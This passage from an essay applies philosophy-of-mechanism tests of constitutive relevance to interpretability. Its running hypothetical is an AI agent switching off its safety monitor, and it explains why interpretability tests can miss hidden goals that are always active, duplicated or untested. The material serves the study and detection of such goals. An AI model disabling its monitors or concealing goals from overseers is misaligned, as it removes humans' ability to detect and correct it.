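3. An ideal intervention on one variable with respect to another reaches the second only through the first.
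4. MM requires an ideal intervention on the phenomenon that changes the component.

Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when someone touches it. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. Suppose that a touch is an ideal intervention on the folding with respect to the release of potassium. The touch changes both, so it must be a cause of both, and there are only three ways to arrange the causes:

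*touch → folding → potassium release*

*touch → potassium release → folding*

*folding ← touch → potassium release*

The top two arrangements contain a causal link between a whole and its part, which assumption 2 forbids. In the bottom one, the touch reaches the potassium by a route that bypasses the folding, which assumption 3 forbids. The touch is therefore not an ideal intervention. By assumption 1, any other way of making the leaves fold would also have to change some component, so it would not be ideal either. An intervention that changes two variables by separate routes is called fat-handed, and if this argument is right, every intervention on a phenomenon is fat-handed.

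No part will ever satisfy MM, so if MM is a necessary condition, nothing is a component of anything. If it is only sufficient, it avoids that conclusion but can't identify any components. Craver and colleagues' point about the logic of the criterion therefore doesn't answer this objection.

They accept that the problem is real and show that it arises even without assumption 1. Because the whole contains the part, it makes no sense to change the whole and then see whether the part responds as if it were separate. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who observed that speaking a whole sentence does not cause the speaking of its first half.

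One way out is to give up assumption 2. Bert Leuridan argued in 2012 that constitutive relevance is a kind of causation that runs in both directions. Few mechanists have followed him, since components and phenomena would then have to cause each other simultaneously. Woodward later relaxed assumption 3 so that an intervention may also act through whatever the phenomenon supervenes on. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that Woodward's matching change to the definition of causation again makes components and phenomena causes of each other. They avoid this by requiring that at least one intervention change the cause strictly before the effect. But the relaxed definition still gives an experimenter little guidance. It exempts only parts that the phenomenon depends on non-causally, and the experiment was supposed to find out whether a part is one of those.

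### Prompts as fat-handed interventions

The problem is easy to reproduce in a language model. If a researcher changes "The keys to the cabinet" to "The key to the cabinet", the next word changes from "are" to "is", and the activity of the head that carries the subject's number changes too. The new prompt changed the head's activity in the course of changing the verb, so the researcher did not first change the choice of verb and then observe the head respond.

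The researcher could instead set the output directly, by adding "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" as though the model had written it. This does not change the head's activity at "cabinet", because later words in a standard language model cannot alter the activations at earlier ones. The added word only becomes input for the next step. A researcher can therefore change the input, which alters both the part and the behaviour, or change the output, which does not affect the part. The researcher cannot change the whole process of choosing a verb and observe the effect on a step within it.

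Many findings about networks start from a comparison of prompts. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction this way, but the comparison alone cannot show whether the direction helps produce refusals or harmful requests just happen to activate it. The evidence that it matters to refusal comes from adding and removing it.

### Krickel's causal reading

Scientists routinely run experiments across levels, so one natural response is that the objection must misdescribe those experiments. Piccinini gives this response in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, where he suggests that experimenters intervene on the input to the whole and then detect a change in one of its parts. Craver and colleagues gave a similar response when they revised MM in 2021.

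Krickel turns the idea into a definition by dividing the phenomenon into stages, or temporal parts. A stage can be a cause or an effect of a component as long as the two do not overlap. On this account, a part's activity is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if and only if:

1. the part lies within the thing that shows the phenomenon, and is active while the phenomenon is going on;
2. some stage of the phenomenon causes the part's activity; and
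3. the part's activity causes some stage of the phenomenon.

Krickel applies this to a mouse in a Morris water maze, a pool of cloudy liquid with a platform hidden under the surface. The hippocampus, a brain region, generates a map of the mouse's surroundings as it swims. If an experimenter had started the mouse in a different place, its hippocampal activity would have differed moments later. If the experimenter had interfered with that activity, the mouse might have taken longer to find the platform. The hippocampus therefore meets both causal conditions, while an ordinary mouse's stomach meets neither.

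The definition suits AI agents well, because an agent's run also unfolds in stages. An agent might read a file that mentions the monitor, have a feature become active a few steps later, and then issue the command to switch off the monitor. The feature is a component if changing the file would have changed the feature's activity and changing that activity would have changed the command. Krickel admits that the definition is hard to test on animals, since it concerns particular events and nobody can intervene on an event that is over. She proposes comparing cases that are as similar as possible. Researchers with full access to a model can do better by restoring the state of a run and repeating it with one activation altered.

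They still have to specify exactly where the phenomenon ends. A feature that affects only how the agent words its final report would meet the third condition if the report counted as a stage of the phenomenon, but not if the phenomenon ended with the command.

A result from one run may also fail to generalise. Krickel imagines a mouse whose weak stomach growls whenever the mouse moves quickly, and the growling disturbs its movements. The growling would be constitutively relevant to that mouse's behaviour, but not to the behaviour of mice in general. Similarly, a feature could be a component of one agent's deletion of one monitor without helping to explain why such agents delete monitors in general.

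Krickel mentions another limit of the proposal in the discussion below Piccinini's post. The proposal implies that the component and the relevant stage of the phenomenon change at different times. That fits a car's engine and the car's movement, but perhaps not the wheels, which turn while the car moves.

### No De-Coupling

Other philosophers accept that interventions on phenomena are fat-handed and try to build a theory on this. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, explains relations between levels in terms of fat-handed interventions. Krickel objects that Romero's version demands too much because it requires every change to a component to change the phenomenon. Different states of a component can sometimes produce the same behaviour.

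Baumgartner and Casini's theory, No De-Coupling, avoids that demand. It starts from the observation that anything that changes a phenomenon also changes at least one of its components, and defines constitution by the impossibility of separating the two. A part is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if and only if it belongs to some set of parts that meets four conditions, which Baumgartner and Casini state in their 2025 paper. In slightly simplified form:

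1. *Parthood:* what the members of the set do is part of the phenomenon in space and time.
2. *Coupling:* every cause of the phenomenon among the variables under study is also a cause of something in the set.
3. *Minimality:* removing any member would break the coupling.
4. *No de-coupling:* the coupling holds however many further variables researchers add to the study.

The minimality requirement excludes redundant parts, such as the car's air conditioning and ashtray. A set containing the engine, transmission, wheels and air conditioning meets the coupling condition, but it would still meet it without the air conditioning.

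The fourth condition is needed because coupling can be an accident of which variables a study includes. Two unrelated things may share every cause in a small study, but a larger study should eventually find a cause that affects only one of them. If researchers keep looking and never find a way to change the phenomenon without changing the set, either the set's members make up the phenomenon or they merely share a great many causes with it. Both explanations predict the same correlations, but only constitution explains why the search for a separate cause keeps failing. Baumgartner and Casini therefore treat the conclusion that the members constitute the phenomenon as an inference to the best explanation.

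Piccinini argues that the incoherence objection also applies to this theory. When someone pushes a cart full of groceries, one push moves both, so it seems wrong to say that the push affects the cart and the groceries by separate causal paths. Krickel replies that interventionists define causal paths by the variables on them, and "cart" and "groceries" are different variables. The argument also works without separate paths, as long as every intervention on the whole changes some part and neither the whole nor the part causes the other. This looks like a disagreement about how to count paths, and little in the theory depends on it.

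### Two kidneys and a bottom bracket

Under No De-Coupling, both kidneys are components, which is a sensible result. Each belongs to some minimal set that meets the conditions, even if they don't belong to the same one. The theory can therefore handle redundancy, which MM cannot if B is a requirement.

The bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle that joins the two pedal arms, is a more contentious case. Craver and colleagues consider it a component because pedalling would not move the bicycle without it. But they concede that interlevel experiments would not identify it as one, because pedalling does not change the bracket and stimulating the bracket does not make the bicycle move. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that if the bracket is a standing condition, it is not a component, because it shares no causes with the bicycle's movement.

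That holds only as long as nobody tampers with the bracket. A vandal who removes it changes the bracket and the bicycle's movement at once, which is the kind of shared cause the coupling condition is about. Similarly, no prompt will change the constant in the language model, but a researcher can change it by editing the network's parameters. It therefore seems best to say in advance which interventions count. If the claim is about how a trained model responds to different inputs, its parameters should stay fixed, and the constant is then a standing condition, not a component.

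### What the theory would require of a claim about a network

Suppose a researcher claims that two layer-20 features are components of the mechanism by which the agent switches off its monitor when it doesn't need to. Parthood is easy to check. The features have to be active during the run, after the agent reads about the monitor and before it issues the command.

Testing coupling takes more work because the researcher has to collect ways of changing whether the agent issues the command, such as telling it to leave monitors alone, giving it more time, or ablating a head in an early layer. Every intervention that succeeds must also change at least one of the two features. Minimality also requires that each feature change under at least one successful intervention that leaves the other unchanged, since otherwise one of them is redundant.

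Applied literally, however, the theory would include only the last stage of the mechanism. The network calculates each word of the command from a final list of numbers, and a researcher can change the command by overwriting that list directly, without touching anything at layer 20. The two features therefore fail the test, and every other set of earlier parts fails for the same reason. The final list passes on its own, since nothing can change the network's choice of word without changing the list (leaving aside edits to the last step of the calculation). From that list alone, a researcher would learn nothing about why the agent issued the command.

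One way to avoid this problem is to test one depth of the network at a time, counting only interventions at that depth or earlier. Overwriting the final list then no longer counts against features at layer 20, and the list can pass a separate test at its own depth. Sterile effects still fail, because if a feature at layer 20 only prepares the agent's later report, the researcher can change the features that affect the command without changing that one. Baumgartner and Casini's theory doesn't include this restriction, but something like it seems necessary wherever later steps of a mechanism depend entirely on earlier ones.

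Even with the restriction, no experiment can conclusively establish constitutive relevance. To show that a feature made a causal difference, a researcher needs only one experiment that ablates the feature, holds everything else fixed and finds that the command changes. Baumgartner and Casini argue that constitution allows no such crucial experiment, even in ideal conditions, because the claim is about every possible cause of the phenomenon and researchers can only ever try some of them.

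A little statistics gives an idea of what a finite search can achieve. Suppose that the researcher draws 300 successful ways of changing the agent's behaviour at random from some large collection, and that all of them also change the set of features. If 1% of the collection could change the behaviour without changing the set, the probability of missing every such case would be:

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

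The researcher can therefore be fairly confident that exceptions make up less than about 1% of that collection. This confidence doesn't extend to kinds of prompts the collection leaves out, such as prompts in another language or instructions from another agent.

A single exception would refute the claim about the set. It would not show that either feature is irrelevant, because the feature might belong to a different set that passes. Showing that a feature is not a component is therefore also inductive, and requires a long, unsuccessful search for a passing set that includes it. Baumgartner and Casini offer no general rule for when to stop searching. They say it depends on the size of the original set, the kind of mechanism and how much researchers already know about it.

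Krickel doubts that scientists reason in this way, and suggests that if shared causes can always account for the data, there may be too little reason to look for a further relation. Şerban and Holm note that the theory's proponents leave open a big practical question. The theory's demands may well be too heavy for routine work on networks, where Krickel's two causal conditions are much easier to test. But a single run can satisfy those conditions, and people who worry about a model's goals usually want to know what it will do in situations that nobody has tried. A researcher making such a general claim has to look for exceptions, including cases where the agent might have a different reason to switch off the monitor.

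## Matched experiments as a test for components

Under No De-Coupling, researchers have to keep searching for exceptions, with no general rule for when to stop. Craver and colleagues' 2021 revision of mutual manipulability requires only a few experiments. They treat a phenomenon as a process from an input to an output, such as from a touch on the worm's head to its backward movement. An experimenter sets off the phenomenon by intervening on the input. The input comes before the parts and doesn't contain them, so this is an ordinary causal experiment and the incoherence objection doesn't apply.

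They call the new criterion matched interlevel experiments (MIE). Four conditions are together enough to show that a part's activity is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon:

1. *Inhibition* (CR1i): when an experimenter sets up the input but prevents or inhibits the part's activity, the output changes or fails to occur.
2. *Stimulation* (CR1e): when an experimenter stimulates the part's activity, the output occurs.
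3. *Recording* (CR2*): when an experimenter sets up the input and the output occurs, the part's activity occurs too.
4. *Matching*: the activity that the experimenter inhibits or stimulates is of the same kind as the recorded activity, and their ranges overlap.

For the worm, an experimenter would silence the neuron ALML and touch the head, then deliver current to ALML without a touch, and finally touch the head while recording from ALML. The experimenter would need to compare that recording with one from an untouched worm, because otherwise a neuron that fires constantly would pass the test.

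Each experiment has a counterpart in interpretability. For example, a feature may help produce an agent's decision to switch off its monitor. In the inhibition experiment, a researcher ablates the feature on a prompt that normally leads the agent to switch the monitor off. In the stimulation experiment, the researcher increases the feature's activation, by steering or patching, on a prompt where the agent would normally leave the monitor alone. In the recording experiment, the researcher compares the feature's activations on the two prompts. Matching limits the ablation and the steering to values the feature takes on ordinary prompts.

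### Why the activities have to match

Without Matching, the three experiments could detect different activities of the same part. For example, brushing the worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and stimulating ALML hard enough can kill it. Brushing cannot kill ALML, because the firing rates it causes are well below the lethal ones, but someone who knew only the first two facts might wrongly conclude that ALML's firing is part of a mechanism by which brushing kills it.

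Activities can also differ in kind. Suppose a neuron fires in oscillating bursts when the worm retreats from a touch, and an experimenter gets the worm to turn by making the same neuron fire steadily at 80 Hz. Both firing patterns can be called "activation", but the experiments have not shown that the bursts have any effect.

Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or when two ranges overlap. In a network, a researcher can at least measure the range of a single activation by recording it on many ordinary prompts, but the range of a combination of activations is harder to measure. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Replacing both activations with their averages, a common form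 of ablation, puts the pair at the centre of the circle. Each activation is then within its normal range, but the pair never takes those values on any real input.

### Lying between input and output

MIE is a way of finding components, and Craver and colleagues give a separate account of what makes something a component. They argue that constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, which means lying on the causal process that leads from the phenomenon's input to its output. In 1956, Hans Reichenbach had defined betweenness through probabilities, roughly by requiring that the intermediate event make the outcome more likely. Wesley Salmon objected that an event can help produce an outcome even though it made that outcome less likely. For example, a shot at goal may go in off the referee's head, although hitting the referee made a goal less likely. Craver and colleagues therefore require a continuous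 process in which the input helps produce the part's activity, which in turn helps produce the output.

They note that this resembles mediation in statistics, where a cause has its effect partly or wholly through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use mediation to organise their survey of interpretability research. One of their examples is a model that refuses a request. The refusal might pass through a representation of toxicity, or through something superficial, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. A model of the first sort is much more likely to refuse the right requests in new situations. The usual measure of a mediator's importance is its indirect effect:

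*indirect effect = m(x, with z = z₁) − m(x, with z set to z₂)*

Here x is the prompt, m is some measure of the output, and z is the mediator. z₁ is the value z naturally takes on this prompt, and z₂ is the value the researcher puts in its place. The researcher may take z₂ from a prompt with the opposite answer, average it over many prompts, or set it to zero. The formula permits any of these, as well as values that never occur naturally, so it needs something like Matching to determine which values count.

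### A toy agent

A network small enough to calculate by hand shows what each test contributes. An agent stands in a corridor with cheese on its right (c = +1) or its left (c = −1), and it always goes to the cheese. It has four hidden units:

*h1 = c, h2 = c, h3 = 1, h4 = 0.1c*

*action = sign of h3 × (h1 + 2g(h4))*

The function g(x) equals x if the absolute value of x exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. The agent goes right if the result is positive, left if it is negative, and stays put if it is zero. h2 has no outgoing connection. With the cheese on the right, h1 is 1 and h4 is 0.1. Since g(0.1) is 0, the result is 1 × (1 + 0) = 1 and the agent goes right.

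The table gives the results of all three experiments on each unit. In the stimulation test, the cheese is on the left and the unit receives the value it would have if the cheese were on the right.

| Unit | Inhibition: cheese right, unit set to 0 | Stimulation: cheese left, unit given its "right" value | Recording: values for left and right | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Stays put | Goes right | −1 and 1 | Component |
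| h2 | Still goes right | Still goes left | −1 and 1 | Correlate |
| h3 | Stays put | Still goes left | 1 and 1 | Standing condition |
| h4 | Still goes right | Still goes left | −0.1 and 0.1 | Correlate |

Only h1 passes every test. Strictly, its inhibition test violates the Matching condition, because h1 is never 0 in an ordinary run. Replacing h1 with −1, its value in a run with the cheese on the left, satisfies the condition, and the agent then goes left. Replacing h3 with its value from that run changes nothing, because h3 is 1 in both runs. Patching from a contrasting prompt therefore rules out standing conditions that would pass a test that sets units to zero.

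The need for Matching is clearest with h4. Suppose a researcher sets h4 to 2, twenty times its ordinary size, while the cheese is on the left. The sum is −1 + 4 = 3, so the agent goes right. Setting h4 to −2 while the cheese is on the right gives 1 − 4 = −3, so the agent goes left. The unit's ordinary activity also varies with the cheese's position, so all three experiments succeed, and h4 has as large an indirect effect as h1. Without Matching, the researcher would have to call h4 a component, although its ordinary values never influence the agent.

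For claims about goals, h3 may be the most interesting unit. Setting it to −1 makes the agent run away from the cheese, so h3 is the closest thing in this network to wanting cheese. But its value never changes, so MIE cannot identify it as a component of the mechanism for going where the cheese is. If the agent also had a connection that turned h3 negative whenever the cheese was poisoned, h3 would pass MIE as a component of the mechanism for avoiding poisoned cheese. Similarly, a goal that a model has in every conversation may look like a standing condition until someone finds an input that changes it.

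### Copies, kidneys and brackets

Now add a fifth unit, h5, which is an exact copy of h1 and also feeds into the sum:

*action = sign of h3 × (h1 + h5 + 2g(h4)), where h5 = c*

If a researcher sets h1 to 0 while the cheese is on the right, h5 still contributes 1 and the agent still goes right. In the stimulation test, h1 becomes 1 while h5 remains −1, so the two cancel out and the agent stays put instead of going right. Both copies therefore fail MIE, although together they are the only units that determine the agent's direction. The agent's failure to move at least hints that h1 matters. With a third copy, even this hint would disappear, because the two unchanged copies would outweigh the changed one.

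Craver and colleagues accept that MIE can miss components that have a backup, such as the kidneys, and those that never change, such as a bicycle's bottom bracket. This is one reason they offer it only as a sufficient condition.

Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, considers this a serious weakness of the whole approach. In many if not most mechanisms, including the worm's retreat, several activities run in parallel and often duplicate one another, whereas Kistler thinks causal betweenness describes only a simple chain. The objection seems too strong against betweenness itself, since two kidneys can both lie between an input and an output, but it is fair against tests that change one part at a time.

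Some of the missed parts are fairly easy to recover. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how parts of a network combine as logic gates. In an AND gate, the effect requires every part. For example, an agent might switch off its monitor only if two features are active, one that activates because the monitor slows the job down and another that activates because nobody has forbidden switching it off. Removing either feature prevents the action, but adding only one doesn't cause it. In an OR gate, either feature is enough, so adding one causes the action, but removing one doesn't prevent it. MIE requires both inhibition and stimulation to succeed, so it can miss the parts of both kinds of gate.

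Interpretability researchers call their versions of the two experiments noising and denoising. Noising puts activations from an altered prompt into a normal run, and denoising puts normal activations into a run on the altered prompt. Chen and colleagues show that noising finds complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that denoising does the reverse, so they combine the two. Mueller similarly recommends including a part if either removing it weakens the behaviour or injecting it produces the behaviour. This rule would admit h3 along with h1 in the toy agent under zero ablation, so it seems best to keep the recording test as well.

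The copies of h1 are harder to find because they cancel or outweigh one another in both experiments. Researchers can change several units at once, but 20 units have more than a million possible combinations, and Mueller concludes that testing all of them is impractical in a real network. A backup that becomes active only when the main part fails is easier to find, because once researchers have found and ablated the main part, they can look for whatever has begun to matter. When all the copies work at the same time, researchers have no obvious place to start.

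A finer measure of the output can also help. Zeroing h1 doesn't change which way the agent goes, but it lowers the sum from 2 to 1. Mueller observed in 2024 that effects in neural networks usually add up in this way, so each part makes a measurable contribution. Mueller also noted that nobody had yet confirmed a case of fully simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. A researcher who records the probability of an action is therefore more likely to find the components that produce it than one who records only whether the action occurred.

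Researchers can also identify a component without matched experiments. Aizawa, in *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, gives the example of Hodgkin and Huxley, who explained currents in nerve fibres by the movement of sodium ions. They couldn't measure sodium flow directly, so they never ran matched experiments on it. Instead, they compared the currents with and without sodium in the surrounding fluid and inferred the best explanation from what they already knew about sodium's charge and concentration. An interpretability researcher might have good reason to believe in a component that fails one of the four conditions, as long as it explains results that rival accounts don't.

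### What "between" might mean

Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue, more fundamentally, that causal betweenness could mean three things and that MIE suits none of them. In the simplest reading, a part is between the input and the output if it lies on a causal path from one to the other. MIE then requires more than is necessary. The recording experiment shows that the input influences the part, and either inhibition or stimulation shows that the part influences the output, so only one of those two is needed. Matching is also unnecessary, because a path exists even if the values involved in its two halves differ.

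Requiring only the two halves helps recover the parts of AND and OR gates, but the path reading is too permissive for claims about what drives behaviour. It counts h4 as a component of the toy agent's mechanism because the cheese influences h4 and some values of h4 would influence the action. Baumgartner and Casini give a medical example with the same structure. The drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and in the example testosterone below a certain threshold causes hair growth. If the drug can never lower testosterone that far, taking it will not grow hair by that route, even though there is a path from the drug to hair growth.

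Another reading would count the bicycle's bracket as a component by including parts that only modulate the process, as h3 does in the toy agent. Baumgartner and Casini call this incoherent because pedalling doesn't influence the bracket, so the bracket isn't causally between pedalling and moving. Dropping the requirement that components be causally between the two would admit far too much, because riding a bicycle also depends on gravity, oxygen and moderate temperatures. Someone could count only the standing conditions that are parts of the bicycle, but Craver and colleagues removed the parthood requirement from MIE and regarded this as an advantage.

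For networks, it would be easy to restore the parthood requirement, since everyone can agree on which activations belong to a model. But the list of modulators would still be extremely long, because it would include every constant the calculation depends on. It seems more useful to keep standing conditions separate and ask, as with h3, whether some other phenomenon makes them vary.

The remaining reading takes betweenness to be a process. Some value of the input must produce a value of the part that, in the same circumstances, makes a difference to the output. This reading excludes both h3 and h4 and gives Matching a purpose, so it is probably what Craver and colleagues intended. Claims about goals usually require it too. Someone who says that an agent switched off its monitor because of a feature means that the feature's actual activity influenced the command, not merely that some other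 activity could have.

### Passing every test in the wrong circumstances

Baumgartner and Casini show that a part can meet all the conditions of MIE even though no influence ever passes through it from the input to the output. Their example is abstract, but it fits the agent and its monitor. The input is a file that mentions the monitor, and the output is the command to switch it off. Two features, F and G, might lie in between. G is active whenever the file mentions the monitor, whereas the behaviour of F depends on which of three kinds of job the agent is doing:

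| Job | When F is active | When the agent switches off the monitor | Experiment that F passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always | When F and G are both active | Inhibition |
| B | Never, unless a researcher activates it | When F is active | Stimulation |
| C | When the file mentions the monitor | When G is active | Recording |

In job A, the file mentions the monitor, both features are active, and the agent switches the monitor off. Ablating F prevents this. In job B, activating F makes the agent switch the monitor off. In job C, mentioning the monitor activates F, and the agent switches the monitor off. F is either on or off in every job, so its values match as well. Yet the file never affects the command through F, because the file doesn't affect F in jobs A and B, and F doesn't affect the command in job C.

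A researcher could run into this problem by averaging over a dataset, without choosing to test each condition on a different job. Chen and colleagues define the standard aim of circuit discovery as finding the part of a network that best reproduces the network's output on average over many pairs of prompts. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of all three jobs. Ablating F stops the command in a third of the cases in which the file mentions the monitor, and activating F causes the command in a third of the cases in which the file doesn't. F also responds to the mention in a third of the jobs. F's effect as a mediator is zero in every job, but these averages make F look like a component with a moderate effect.

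Real datasets can mix mechanisms in a similar way. Mueller describes a study by Marks and colleagues of how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists, such as by writing "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. They found that two mechanisms produce this seemingly single behaviour. One promotes the next item in a sequence, and the other copies earlier elements of the list. If a dataset mixes prompts that rely on different mechanisms, its averages may not describe what happens on any single prompt.

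Baumgartner and Casini recommend blocking the other path in a stable context, an established test from the literature on causation. To test F, a researcher would hold G at the value it has when the file doesn't mention the monitor, and then add the mention. The command doesn't change in any of the three jobs, so no influence passes through F. If the researcher holds F fixed instead, adding the mention changes the command in job C, so influence passes through G. The test correctly identifies G as a component and F as something else.

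The test works only if the researcher knows which other paths exist, can intervene on them precisely and can keep the circumstances constant. Biologists often lack that knowledge, but patching can supply much of it in a network. The researcher runs the agent on a file that doesn't mention the monitor, and replaces only F's activation with its value from an otherwise identical run in which the file mentions it. Everything else in that layer keeps its original value, which blocks all the other paths through the layer at once. In jobs A and B, F has the same value in both runs, and in job C, changing it has no effect. Both runs must use the same job, because if the researcher copied F from job A into job B, the agent would switch off the monitor and F would look important again.

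Redundant parts have to be blocked in a different way. If two other copies of h1 stay at −1 while the researcher changes h1 to 1, they still outweigh it. The researcher has to set them to zero, after which the action follows h1 alone and h1 passes every test. Likewise, a surgeon could show that one kidney regulates the blood plasma by first removing the other. So a patching experiment that finds no effect rules out a simple route through that part, but the part may still contribute to the action alongside others.

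### Why a failed test doesn't rule out a hidden goal

If a feature fails any of the four conditions, we can't infer whether it is a component. Baumgartner and Casini regard this as a major loss, because mutual manipulability was supposed to separate components from everything else. They point to a debate about whether objects outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. One example is a wearable device that displays holograms of proteins for someone working out their structure. Several philosophers have proposed MIE as a neutral way to settle such cases, but it can only support the claim that the device is part of the process, since a failed test leaves the question open.

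A company that wants to show that its model has no hidden goal faces the same problem. Its researchers might test thousands of features and find none that passes MIE for any suspicious behaviour. The model could still have a hidden goal that is active in every run, like h3, that is stored in several copies, or that affects behaviour only in situations the researchers didn't test. MIE can support the claim that a particular feature helps to produce a particular behaviour, but to show that no such feature exists, the company needs evidence about how often its search would have missed one.

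The miss rate greatly affects how much finding nothing lowers the chance of a hidden goal. Suppose the researchers initially put that chance at 20%, and their tests never raise a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2% if the tests miss 10% of hidden goals, but only to about 13% if they miss 60%. The researchers could estimate the miss rate by deliberately training hidden goals into other models and counting how many the tests find. But goals that arise during ordinary training may be more redundant, or harder to trigger, than deliberately trained ones.

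## Information that can be read out but is not used

Researchers who search a model for a hidden goal often begin with probes, because a probe needs only recorded activations and some labels. If a probe predicts whether an agent is about to switch off its monitor, the activations must differ between the two kinds of run. MIE's recording experiment provides the same sort of evidence, which can't replace inhibition or stimulation. In the toy agent, a probe on h2 would give the position of the cheese without error, although h2 has no outgoing connection.

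A probe's success may not even show that the recording condition is met. The condition concerns what a part of the network does, and a probe adds a calculation of its own. For example, the word a model is processing can nearly always be read from its activations, so a powerful probe for nouns could memorise which words are usually nouns. It would then succeed even if the network didn't distinguish nouns from verbs.

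### Checking the probe itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by giving probes a second, meaningless task. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to sort words into 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word a part of speech at random, so "cabinet" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

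| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes looked equally good on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned the random labels almost as well. Selectivity can also change which part of a network looks most informative. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were more selective.

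Control tasks are a rough check on how much the probe itself contributes to accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a simple lookup table does very well on them, because each word always has the same random label, whereas an ambiguous word can have different real labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the probe reads a network with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe.

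The idea still applies to goals. A team that probes for sabotage could give each code repository a random label and train the same probe on those labels. If the probe learns them easily, it may be detecting sabotage by recognising the repositories that contained the sabotage examples.

A simple probe can still point to the wrong part. In the toy agent, the cheese's position equals h1, but it also equals ten times h4, whose ordinary values have no effect. An unrestricted linear probe may rely on either. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, favours h1 over h4 but would still give h2 as much weight as h1. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that unrestricted linear probes decoded their targets but tended to find directions that failed under intervention. Ridge probes mostly passed, but only after the researchers used interventions to choose the penalty's size.

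### A map of the maze

Arghal and colleagues, who left the useless key in a grid world, also looked for goals inside the agent. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. It received a grid as text in its prompt, with symbols for the walls, the goal and its own position, and had to give the next step on a shortest route to the goal. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 cells, and from open floors to mazes.

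The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a habit such as going right. However, the useless key easily distracted it. When two routes were equally short and one contained the key, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs.

The researchers wanted to know whether the model's mistakes came from weak pursuit of the goal or a poor grasp of the grid. They recorded activations at three formatting tokens between the prompt and the model's reasoning. They then used a probe to classify a cell as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding outside the grid, given these activations and the cell's coordinates. Repeating this for every cell produced what they call a cognitive map. A probe with a hidden layer classified about 70% of cells correctly overall.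 On 11×11 grids it classified 75.7% correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

Arghal and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. But the design would have produced a gap anyway. The linear probe's score for "goal" has this form:

*score = w · activations + u × column + v × row + constant*

A change in the activations raises or lowers this score equally for every cell. The probe therefore can't use the activations to distinguish a grid with the goal in column 3 from one with the goal in column 8, even if the network stores each cell along its own direction. Training a separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test.

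The probe with a hidden layer could also have gained some accuracy from the coordinates alone. If walls surround every grid, as in the example in the prompt, 40 of the 121 cells in an 11×11 grid are always walls. Arghal and colleagues report no control task for the map probes. One possible control would be to pair the activations with maps of the wrong grids.

Coordinates can't explain how well the probe found the goal, though. It labelled 83% to 99% of true goal cells correctly, depending on grid size, but often gave neighbouring cells the same label. Its best single guess was on average less than two steps from the goal, even on the largest grids. The activations therefore contain a blurred map, with the agent and the goal in roughly the right places.

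### Does the model act on the map?

If the model uses this map, some of its wrong moves should be right according to the map. Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on each decoded map and found that 82.5% of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

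That conclusion needs a baseline for how often moves would look right by chance. On a nearly open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a map with the goal in a random place would make nearly half of all moves look right. In a maze, usually only one move is right, so the figure would be about a quarter. The decoded maps accounted for 88.4% of mistakes on grids with few walls, well above the baseline of nearly half, but only 37.4% in mazes.

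The real grid also predicted the model's moves more accurately (about 87%) than the decoded map did. The reported rates imply that on 15×15 grids, roughly 13 moves in 100 were right only on the decoded map and 13 were right only on the real grid. On 7×7 grids, the figures were about 1 and 9. The model evidently had better information about the grid than the probe recovered from the formatting tokens.

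After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, but the model's next move became easier to predict. A second kind of probe predicted up to ten future moves from the activations at once, so it could not base later guesses on earlier ones. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative, but the probe got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because agents often walk in straight lines.

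### Why the patches failed

To test whether the model used this information, Arghal and colleagues ran it on pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. They copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer's activations didn't change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. The move changed only when they copied activations across all layers at once, at the tokens that represented the grid or at the token just before the answer.

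Those two successes were almost guaranteed. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer is nearly the same as writing the other answer, so we learn little from either edit about what happens between the grid and the answer.

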